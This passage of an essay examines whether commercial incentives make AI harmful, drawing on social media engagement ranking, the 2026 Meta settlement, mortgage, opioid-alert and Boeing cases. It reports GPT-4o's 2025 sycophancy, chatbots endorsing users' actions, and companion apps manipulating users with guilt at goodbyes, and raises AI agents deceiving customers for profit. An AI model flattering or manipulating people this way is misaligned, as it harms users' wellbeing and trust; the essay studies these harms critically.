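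Some accelerationists do not appeal to human welfare. One of the founding texts of effective accelerationism, from 2022, presents the growth of intelligence as a tendency of the universe that people should assist, and says the movement has no particular loyalty to biological life. Someone who accepts that might not mind how the production web scenario ends. Andreessen's case for growth, which depends on growth being good for people, is the one that deserves an answer.

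The economist Charles Jones, who studies long-run growth, weighed that benefit against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises income by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner who cares about people's welfare has to decide when to stop. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. The planner should continue until:

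v = g/δ

Here g/δ is 10, and Jones starts v at about 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and less need of extra income. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, the planner continues for 40 years, income rises about 55-fold, and people run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 per cent. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI makes them live longer, because they are then weighing the lives at risk against longer lives as well as higher income.

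This supports Andreessen in one respect, because it shows that a sensible person could accept real danger for the sake of growth. It also shows that the promise of growth is not decisive, since a modest change in how much people value extra income cuts the time before stopping by almost nine-tenths. Jones's planner is also able to stop, whereas firms caught in a prisoner's dilemma might carry on even if they all agreed that four and a half years was enough.

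Restraint also doesn't have to reduce growth. In the case of the town, the plan raises profit by $10 million but lowers total dollar value by $20 million, so it does badly by Friedman's own standard. A rule that made the firm pay for the damage would stop this plan while allowing plans that create more value than they destroy. Broad limits on AI are harder to defend on these grounds because they would block useful projects along with harmful ones. How much good these limits would prevent depends partly on whether Kapoor and his colleagues are right about institutions. If promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, discovering the next one a year later might not delay any cure.

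### The points of fact in dispute

People who see profit-seeking as the hazard disagree with all these critics partly about values, such as how much extra income is worth. But they also make different predictions about six matters of fact:

1. **Whether correction comes in time.** Kapoor and his colleagues expect the slow spread of AI to leave room for reform. Their opponents expect harm to build up faster than institutions can respond, or to weaken them first.
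2. **How AI agents behave under a profit goal.** Christiano's argument needs systems that serve their owners honestly. Outsiders also need to know whether such systems would deceive customers or fix prices when that pays.
3. **Whether firms over-automate.** Optimists expect new work to replace the old. The worry is that each firm gains by replacing its own staff while all of them lose customers.
4. **Whether rivalry lowers safety.** Competition could lead developers to cut corners, or it could reward the ones whose products customers trust.
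5. **Whether people keep influence.** Christiano's shareholders remain in charge because they own the firms. People who live by their wages might lose their bargaining power, and perhaps some of their political power, if the economy no longer needs their work.
6. **Whether anyone can govern the pressure.** Shulman relies on a few powerful governments and Jones on a planner who can stop. Critch fears that boards and countries will fail to reach a bargain even when all of them want one.

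## Social media and chatbots tuned to hold attention

Companies used machine learning to optimize commercial metrics long before today's AI agents existed. Social media services choose which posts billions of people see, and most rely on advertising, so their revenue depends on how long people keep looking. Their record is relevant to two of the disputed points: whether a system that does its job well can harm people because its objective is only a proxy, and whether anyone corrects the harm in time.

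### How engagement ranking works

Someone who opens Facebook or X could see any of hundreds of recent posts, so the service has to put them in order. Computer scientists call software that does this a recommender system. People often assume that it is an impenetrable black box, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that a lot is known about how it operates. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this particular user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. The service multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

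score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is a predicted probability (or a predicted viewing time) and each w is its weight. After some further steps, such as removing banned material, the posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

People at the company decide how much each response predicted by the model counts towards a post's ranking. In code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted abuse report counted against a post 738 times as heavily as a predicted like counted in its favour. Engagement ranking can therefore account for displeasure, but only when users show it in a way the company records. If a post upsets someone and they write an angry reply, the company's data may show only that they replied.

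### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Internal documents that Metz described for CNN Business show that the company quickly decided to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", which it launched in early 2018. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, even an angry face, earned five, as Nieman Lab (2021) reported. A substantial comment could earn 30, and the total also depended on how closely the people involved knew each other.

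Suppose 100 people see a holiday photo, 20 like it and one writes a long comment. The photo earns 50 points. An insulting political post shown to the same 100 people earns 175 points with only five likes, because four people click the angry face and five write long comments.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the *Wall Street Journal*, described an email that Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, sent to a Facebook official in autumn 2018. Peretti complained that the most divisive content was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly.

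Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage, and that misinformation and toxic content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told the researchers that the change to the News Feed had forced them to be more negative, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. The same article reports that the company's leadership resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce engagement.

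Facebook defended the change, arguing that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the company existed. This is true, but complaints from publishers can't show how much the new weights added. A later change gives better evidence. Merrill and Oremus's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), in the *Washington Post*, reported that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity did not fall. So the company had accepted these side effects for more than two years to protect engagement that, at least in this case, it would not have lost.

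### What experiments have found

Outside researchers have tried to separate the effect of ranking from other political influences. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked about 800 Twitter users in early 2023 to rate posts picked for them by the engagement algorithm and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it picked.

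This is direct evidence that what engages people differs from what they say they want. A better measure would not necessarily solve every problem, though. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but the new order risked reinforcing echo chambers because people tended to rate their own side's posts more highly.

The largest experiments found little effect on political attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them a chronological feed for three months. These people spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil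 content but more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes barely differed from those of people who kept the usual feed. In another experiment of about the same size, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut how much people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had adopted emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group did not see the normal feed. This problem weakens the findings about misinformation more than the findings about attitudes.

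Two experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 US campaign and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. Feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer in the first group and about two points colder in the second, on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this to the change that normally takes about three years in the United States. The extension let them run the experiment without X's permission, whereas most earlier researchers had depended on a platform's cooperation.

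Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. The views of people who switched the other way did not shift in the opposite direction, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party.

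That asymmetry makes the 2020 results less reassuring, because Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, and switching it off had no effect on X either. All these experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users while publishers and politicians kept writing for everyone else, so they could not detect the algorithm's effect on what people chose to publish, which worried Facebook's researchers most. But nobody has shown that this effect is large, and the X results may depend heavily on the particular content that X promoted in 2023.

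The measured effects on mood are also small. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. On a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression, those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations and those who left Instagram by 0.04. A few people could still suffer serious harm even if the average effect is this small, and the participants were adults, whereas the biggest legal case against Meta concerned children.

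### The Meta settlement of August 2026

In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court. They accused the company of deceiving the public about the risks of its platforms, using features that induced compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's attempt to dispose of the claims before trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that she found the two sides still disputed the facts about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its youngest users. She also ruled that if the federal children's privacy law applied, Meta had not complied with the law's rules on parental notice and consent.

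The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August with the claims of four states. Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, that the company consistently put profits above safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them. He said of Meta that if users step away, "they are not going to make any money". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend the company's record, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was still due to testify when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August. The judge approved the deal the same day.

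The Oakland jury therefore never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone or whether its design had harmed children. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Juries elsewhere had found against the company. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or operating their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). It awarded one woman a total of $6 million, and Meta lost a separate trial in New Mexico, with damages of $375 million (Michigan Public, 2026, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*). Both companies disputed the Los Angeles verdict, which concerned one person's injuries, not those of teenagers in general.

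Under the settlement, Meta must limit how long under-18s can use Facebook and Instagram and block them at night unless a parent agrees otherwise. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Meta must also silence most notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default, bar filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and get better at detecting users' ages. Teenagers can choose a feed without personalised recommendations. Most of the obligations last ten years, and an independent auditor will report on them to a committee of attorneys general.

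Some of the settlement's terms depend on Meta's rivals. According to *Meta's Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the stricter limits on use take effect if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all sign similar settlements, become subject to equivalent laws or adopt equivalent rules voluntarily.

| | Terms Meta must meet now | Terms if rivals follow |
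|---|---|---|
| **Daily limit** | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app, two in total |
| **Night block** | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| **Payment over ten years** | About $12.2 billion | About $17.2 billion |

The tighter daily limit would take an hour a day from a teenager who uses only Instagram, but would change nothing for one who splits two hours evenly between the apps. The payments in the table follow the settlement's schedules, which PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* adds up. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives a total of $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate deal with Texas. Meta says the last $5 billion or so also depends on YouTube and TikTok each paying a matching sum, with half of that money tied to each company.

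Even the full $17 billion is small compared with Meta's 2025 revenue, which Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts at $201 billion. Spread over ten years, it comes to about three days' revenue a year. The changes to the apps could cost Meta more than the payments, because it can show teenagers fewer advertisements if they spend less time there.

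That explains the terms about rivals. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so limits on one company do little good. This may well be true, but Meta would also have reason to say it if it feared losing young users to TikTok. Calvert observes that Meta would be at less of a disadvantage if its competitors made the same changes. The states and Meta were in effect trying to solve a prisoner's dilemma by having Meta and its rivals follow the same rule.

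The payment clause in Meta's settlement with US states is unusual because Meta pays more if its rivals join. Gioino (2026), in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*, contrasts it with the 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies, in which a company that signed could pay less if it lost market share to companies that had not. Meta's clause gives the states a reason to recruit its rivals, but the rivals gain nothing from Meta's extra payment. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the clause a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it. Keller also objects that private deals let states obtain restrictions that the US constitution's protection of free speech might prevent them from passing as laws, without the public having a chance to challenge them.

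In September, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, refused to join Meta's settlement, saying that YouTube had already invested heavily in safety for young users (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*). TikTok settled only with Alabama. It will pay the state at least $100 million, and up to $300 million if 40 other attorneys general sign similar agreements (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*). Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's.

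Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, judge that the settlement also leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact. It doesn't address infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as a user reaches the bottom of the screen. New York's rules, due to take effect on 25 January 2027, go further by banning personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and they apply to every large platform.

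A court can now enforce limits that Meta could once have dropped. But the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. A child who was 13 when that report came out was 18 by the time Meta agreed to the new protections, and too old to be covered by them.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

Developers can tune chatbots to win users' approval, much as platforms tune the ranking of posts to hold attention. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer collects ratings of its answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A high rating is only a proxy for how much an answer helped, just as watch time is only a proxy for how much a viewer valued a video. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy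 in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

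In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong. But users tend to favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the added signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

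A hypothetical example shows how changing a signal's weight could do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' approval gives them 5 and 9. If approval has a quarter of the main signal's weight, the frank answer scores higher, 9.25 to 8.25. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 15 to 13. As on Facebook in 2018, the system works as designed, and the problem comes from how the signals are weighted.

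OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as a reason to stop a release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users of the new version had been more likely to come back each day. They also reported that in October 2025, under heavy competition, the head of ChatGPT set a goal of raising daily users 5 per cent by the end of the year.

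Researchers have since trained language models directly for sales, votes or clicks in experiments, but the GPT-4o update went to real customers. It gives some support to both sides. OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, far faster than Facebook changed its weights, because the flattery was so blatant that users made fun of it. Subtler flattery may bring in customers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

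In these cases the person on the other side of the quarrel is also harmed, but has no say in which chatbot the user picks. The user may not want the problem fixed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested at losing a model they found warmer that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

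### Advertising and companion products

A company gains more from holding a chatbot user's attention when it sells advertising than when it charges a flat subscription. A subscriber pays $20 a month whether they send 10 messages or 1,000, and the company spends more on computing to answer the extra messages. With advertising, each additional conversation gives the company another chance to show an ad.

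In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for people on its free and cheapest plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also promised not to optimise for time spent in the product. Meta had begun using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see in December 2025. Anthropic said that its chatbot, Claude, would not carry advertisements, partly because they would give the company a reason to optimise for engagement. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less revenue by making this promise than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would.

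Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its plan to show advertisements, expected the first ones to follow the company's principles. In *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026), she worried that later ones might not, because a business that depends on advertising has a growing incentive to override its own rules. O'Reilly describes a similar change at Amazon, whose search results at first helped shoppers find the best products. As growth slowed, the company gave more of the top places to paid listings, and shoppers kept clicking there out of habit. The most-clicked advertisements were on average 17 per cent more expensive than the products Amazon's own algorithm would have put first, and ranked 33 per cent lower on its measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon disputed the research, saying it overstated limited data and that the company clearly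 marks sponsored results. Users would find such a change harder to notice in a chatbot that gives one answer instead of a page of results.

Companies that run companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, have the most direct interest in keeping a conversation going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot answered the goodbye with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In controlled experiments with 3,300 adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the more manipulative messages made them more inclined to give up the app. A company that judged these messages only by the next ten minutes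 of use would keep them, even though they might increase cancellations a few months later.

Lawmakers and courts have responded to companion chatbots sooner than they did to social media. After families sued Character.AI, a large companion service, over harm to their children, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. The law lets people sue if a violation injures them, but it still lets companies train companions on how long adults keep talking.

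## Mortgage finance, opioid marketing and air travel as historical tests

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, but the outcomes in three older industries are clearer. Mortgage lending in the United States led to the financial crisis of 2008, opioid makers helped cause an epidemic of addiction, and airlines became much safer while competing hard on price. Five questions help to compare these industries: what companies optimised for, what harm they failed to account for, who could see that harm, how long it took to correct, and what brought about the correction.

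### Mortgages that only had to be sold

The fullest official account of the 2008 financial crisis comes from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel that Congress set up to find the causes. The Commission's staff explain in *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010) that until the early 1970s, American lenders usually kept a mortgage until the borrower had repaid it, so a lender that made a bad loan bore the loss. Securitisation let a lender instead sell the loan to an investment bank, which pooled it with thousands of others and sold investors the right to share in the payments.

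A lender that earned $4,000 on each loan it made and sold would bring in $4 million from a thousand loans, whether 30 or 300 of the borrowers later defaulted. Lenders therefore tried to sell as many loans as they could, and paid their staff accordingly. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how Long Beach Mortgage, part of the bank Washington Mutual, based its incentive plan on volume. Lenders also paid brokers extra for putting borrowers into more expensive loans, often without the borrowers' knowledge. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at the lender New Century, told the Commission that the definition of a good loan had changed from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold".

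Avoiding risky loans was expensive for lenders. Wells Fargo chose not to offer one popular product, the option adjustable-rate mortgage, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. Its chief executive told the Commission that this decision lost the bank revenue and volume, although it went on making other high-risk loans. A Citigroup banker recalled a decision to "hold our nose" and buy loans with unverified incomes to stay in business. The chief executive of Countrywide, the largest lender, warned colleagues in 2004 and 2005 that some of its loans could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe", but the company kept making them. Wells Fargo's restraint cost it money for a few years but did not put it out of business, and it outlived both Countrywide and Washington Mutual.

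### How sensible models failed together

Investors in a pool of mortgages take different risks. In a 2006 deal that the Commission examined, the riskiest 22 per cent of the securities absorbed losses first, and the other 78 per cent were rated triple-A, the top rating. A simplified example is a pool of 1,000 equal loans divided in this way, where each borrower has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and each default loses half the loan. If borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce, about 100 will default, and almost never more than 140. The triple-A investors lose nothing unless more than 440 borrowers default. But if house prices fall everywhere and raise each borrower's chance of default to 50 per cent, about 500 will default and the triple-A investors will lose money.

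The rating agency Moody's built its models partly on data from years when most borrowers repaid. The models simulated many possible economic futures, but house prices rose on average across those simulations, and the models gave little weight to a sharp national fall. Moody's introduced a model designed for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, only after house prices had peaked.

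Each company's reasoning made some sense on its own. A lender could expect a struggling borrower to sell the house or refinance while its price was rising. A bank that had sold its loans could regard the risk as gone. Investors who had no data on individual loans could rely on the ratings, and regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. But all this reasoning depended on house prices, so it all failed together when prices fell. Many banks had also borrowed so heavily that a modest fall in the value of their assets could ruin them.

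Keeping loans instead of selling them did not fully protect a lender. Golden West, a California lender, kept its option mortgages and simulated what would happen if house prices fell. Its losses stayed low for years but jumped after the bank Wachovia bought it and the housing market declined.

Moody's rated $869 billion of mortgage securities triple-A in 2006, and 83 per cent were later downgraded, according to figures from the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010). Rating agencies had a financial reason to be generous, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

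*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) examined whether rating agencies favoured banks that brought them a lot of business. Between 2004 and 2006, investors demanded a higher return on securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers, which suggests that they already distrusted the ratings. The large issuers' securities later lost more of their value. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive instead blamed an unprecedented downturn, and pointed out that the 2006 loans had at first performed much as similar loans did in the 2001 recession. Both explanations could be right, since an agency that depends on issuers for its income has little reason to look for faults in an optimistic model.

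### Four years of warnings

Many people outside the industry saw part of the problem. Consumer groups complained to Congress about the loans, and several states passed laws against predatory lending. Federal regulators then ruled that national banks could ignore those laws. Banks in the United States can choose between a state and a national charter, and the head of the agency that supervised national banks openly promoted exemption from state laws as a benefit of the national charter. After the agency confirmed the exemption in 2004, three large banks switched to national charters, which increased the agency's budget.

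In mortgage lending, competition between regulators rewarded the more lenient one, whereas Critch hopes that regulators can compete to find solutions to AI risks. The agency replied that it was only responding to states that had become more aggressive. It also pointed out that lenders supervised only by states had made more than half of the riskier loans.

The Commission criticized the Federal Reserve most strongly, which could have set lending standards for the whole market and did not. About four years passed between Countrywide's first internal warning and the panic of September 2008, and the lending stopped because house prices collapsed. By the time the Commission reported, the crisis had left 26 million people without enough work, led to four million foreclosures and erased $11 trillion of personal wealth, according to the American Library Association's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry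 Report*. In 2010, Congress passed a law requiring lenders to check that borrowers can repay, and the detailed rule took effect in 2014.

Only six of the ten commissioners signed the main report, and Democratic leaders in Congress had chosen all six. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a dissent by Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes, including a credit bubble fed by money from abroad. The economist Paul Krugman had told the Commission that large inflows of foreign money also financed housing bubbles in Spain, Ireland and the Baltic countries. According to PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground*, the three dissenters agreed with the majority that lenders and securitisation were partly to blame.

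The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he complained that the majority had described the crisis without explaining what caused it. The other nine commissioners rejected his explanation, according to HuffPost's *Non-Partisan FCIC Report Draws Partisan Dissent*. The majority found that the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had followed rather than led Wall Street into risky loans.

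This disagreement affects how much we can learn about profit-seeking from the crisis. If Wallison is right, we can learn very little. If the other three dissenters are right, the pursuit of fees did so much damage partly because borrowing was unusually cheap, and the same incentives might do much less harm when it costs more.

### Paid alerts in doctors' software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied doctors with software for keeping patients' records. It made its money from drug company advertising rather than software sales, according to the law firm Dorsey (2020). The software could also show doctors alerts with treatment advice during a patient's visit.

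The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that the vendor, Practice Fusion, admitted asking an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion also admitted that the opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and that it had promised the opioid maker a good return from the extra prescriptions. The alerts also conflicted with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, according to Dorsey.

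The two companies optimised the number of prescriptions and left out the harm of addiction, which fell on patients and their families. Doctors could see the alert but not the payment behind it, and patients could see neither, so customers who might have objected to the payment had no reason to leave. The Department's account does not mention pressure from rivals, so the case supports the premises about proxies and externalities but not the one about competition.

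On 27 January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million. More than $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including claims about 13 similar deals with drug companies and claims that it had made false statements to get its software certified. The company did not admit the civil claims. Doctors had written prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, so correction took up to six years and required action by federal prosecutors. An independent body must now approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it.

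The criminal penalty was about 26 times the opioid maker's payment. A company that compared only those two sums would have taken the deal if it thought prosecutors had less than a 1-in-26 chance of catching it.

Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that prosecutors called the opioid maker only "Pharma Co. X". Later that year, Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to federal charges that included paying Practice Fusion. The alert was a late and small part of Purdue's sales effort. The company had launched its opioid OxyContin in 1996, sent representatives to persuade doctors to prescribe it, and pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading people about the risk of addiction. Opioid prescribing in the United States was already falling before the alert appeared, so the alert cannot explain the epidemic, and the Justice Department gives no estimate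 of how many of the prescriptions doctors would have written anyway. The alert is still the closest of these cases to the worry about AI assistants, because a company sold influence over professional advice and the software did what the buyer wanted.

### Why flying became safer

US airlines became much safer between the mid-1990s and the 2010s, although a simple account of competitive pressure would predict that they cut corners on safety. They have been free to set their own fares since 1978, and several large ones have gone bankrupt. In the late 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set a goal of reducing the fatality rate by 80 per cent within about ten years. Barnett (2019) found that the risk of death per flight on US airlines fell by 95 per cent between 1994–96 and 2007–15. A passenger's risk fell even further, from one death in 2.2 million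 boardings to one in 127 million.

The worldwide trend is similar. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study*. The risk of death roughly halved each decade. Barnett credits technology such as collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. He and Reig Torra measured the trend but did not test these explanations, though it is fairly clear how investigation, certification and liability could each counteract the pressure to cut corners.

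The National Transportation Safety Board looks for the probable cause of each accident and publishes what it finds, so rival airlines can learn from one airline's crash. It does not regulate airlines, which leaves it free to criticise the regulator. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission compared its work to the Board's. But the Board is permanent, whereas Congress created the Commission only after the financial system had failed, and the Commission closed soon after it reported.

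Certification rules require a manufacturer to get the regulator's approval before a new aircraft design can carry passengers. In the prisoner's dilemma between a careful company and a hasty one, this requirement removes much of the gain from haste, because neither can sell an unapproved aircraft.

After a plane crash, the victims' families can sue the airline and the manufacturer. A crash is sudden and public, and investigators can usually trace its cause, so a court can make the responsible company pay. It is much harder to hold a company liable for a mortgage that passed through a broker, a lender and an investment bank before the borrower defaulted.

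Airlines would also have a reason to prevent crashes without any institution, because the people most at risk are their own customers, who would avoid an airline that crashed often. The same safeguards do not reduce aviation's carbon emissions, which mostly harm people who are not on board.

Technology alone probably does not explain the improvement. In 2018–22, the risk per boarding in the countries with the weakest safety records was 36.5 times that in the strongest group, even though airlines worldwide fly many of the same aircraft types. The two groups also differ in wealth and training, so regulation cannot fully explain the gap.

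### How the safeguards weakened at Boeing

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient aircraft from Airbus, its main rival. The FAA approved it on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, because it was the 12th model derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The new model included software called MCAS, which could push the nose down even if only one sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

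In October 2018, Boeing's MCAS software reacted to a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the same software contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157. After an 18-month investigation, the House committee released a report, written by Democratic majority staff, that lists production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment among five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing had dismissed or failed to address some of its employees' concerns about MCAS, according to AirInsight (2020).

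Certification should have caught the fault. But the FAA had delegated some of its duties to Boeing employees, and it sometimes overruled its own technical experts, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* explains. This delegation had the same weakness as mortgage ratings, because the people judging the product depended on the company selling it.

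Regulators did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash, and US airlines could not fly it again for about 20 months. Even with both crashes included, the worldwide risk of flying was lower in 2018–22 than in the decade before. The airlines' record is good evidence that companies can compete hard and still operate safely, but Boeing's experience suggests that this depends on someone independent checking the product.

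### From these industries to AI

| | Mortgages | Paid alerts | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What companies optimised** | Loans sold | Opioid prescriptions | Speed and cost of a new model |
| **Cost left out** | Defaults that came together | Addiction | Risk of a crash |
| **Who could see it** | Lenders, consumer groups, states | Practice Fusion and the opioid maker | Some Boeing employees |
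| **Time to correction** | About four years from an early internal warning | Up to six years | Under five months from the first crash |
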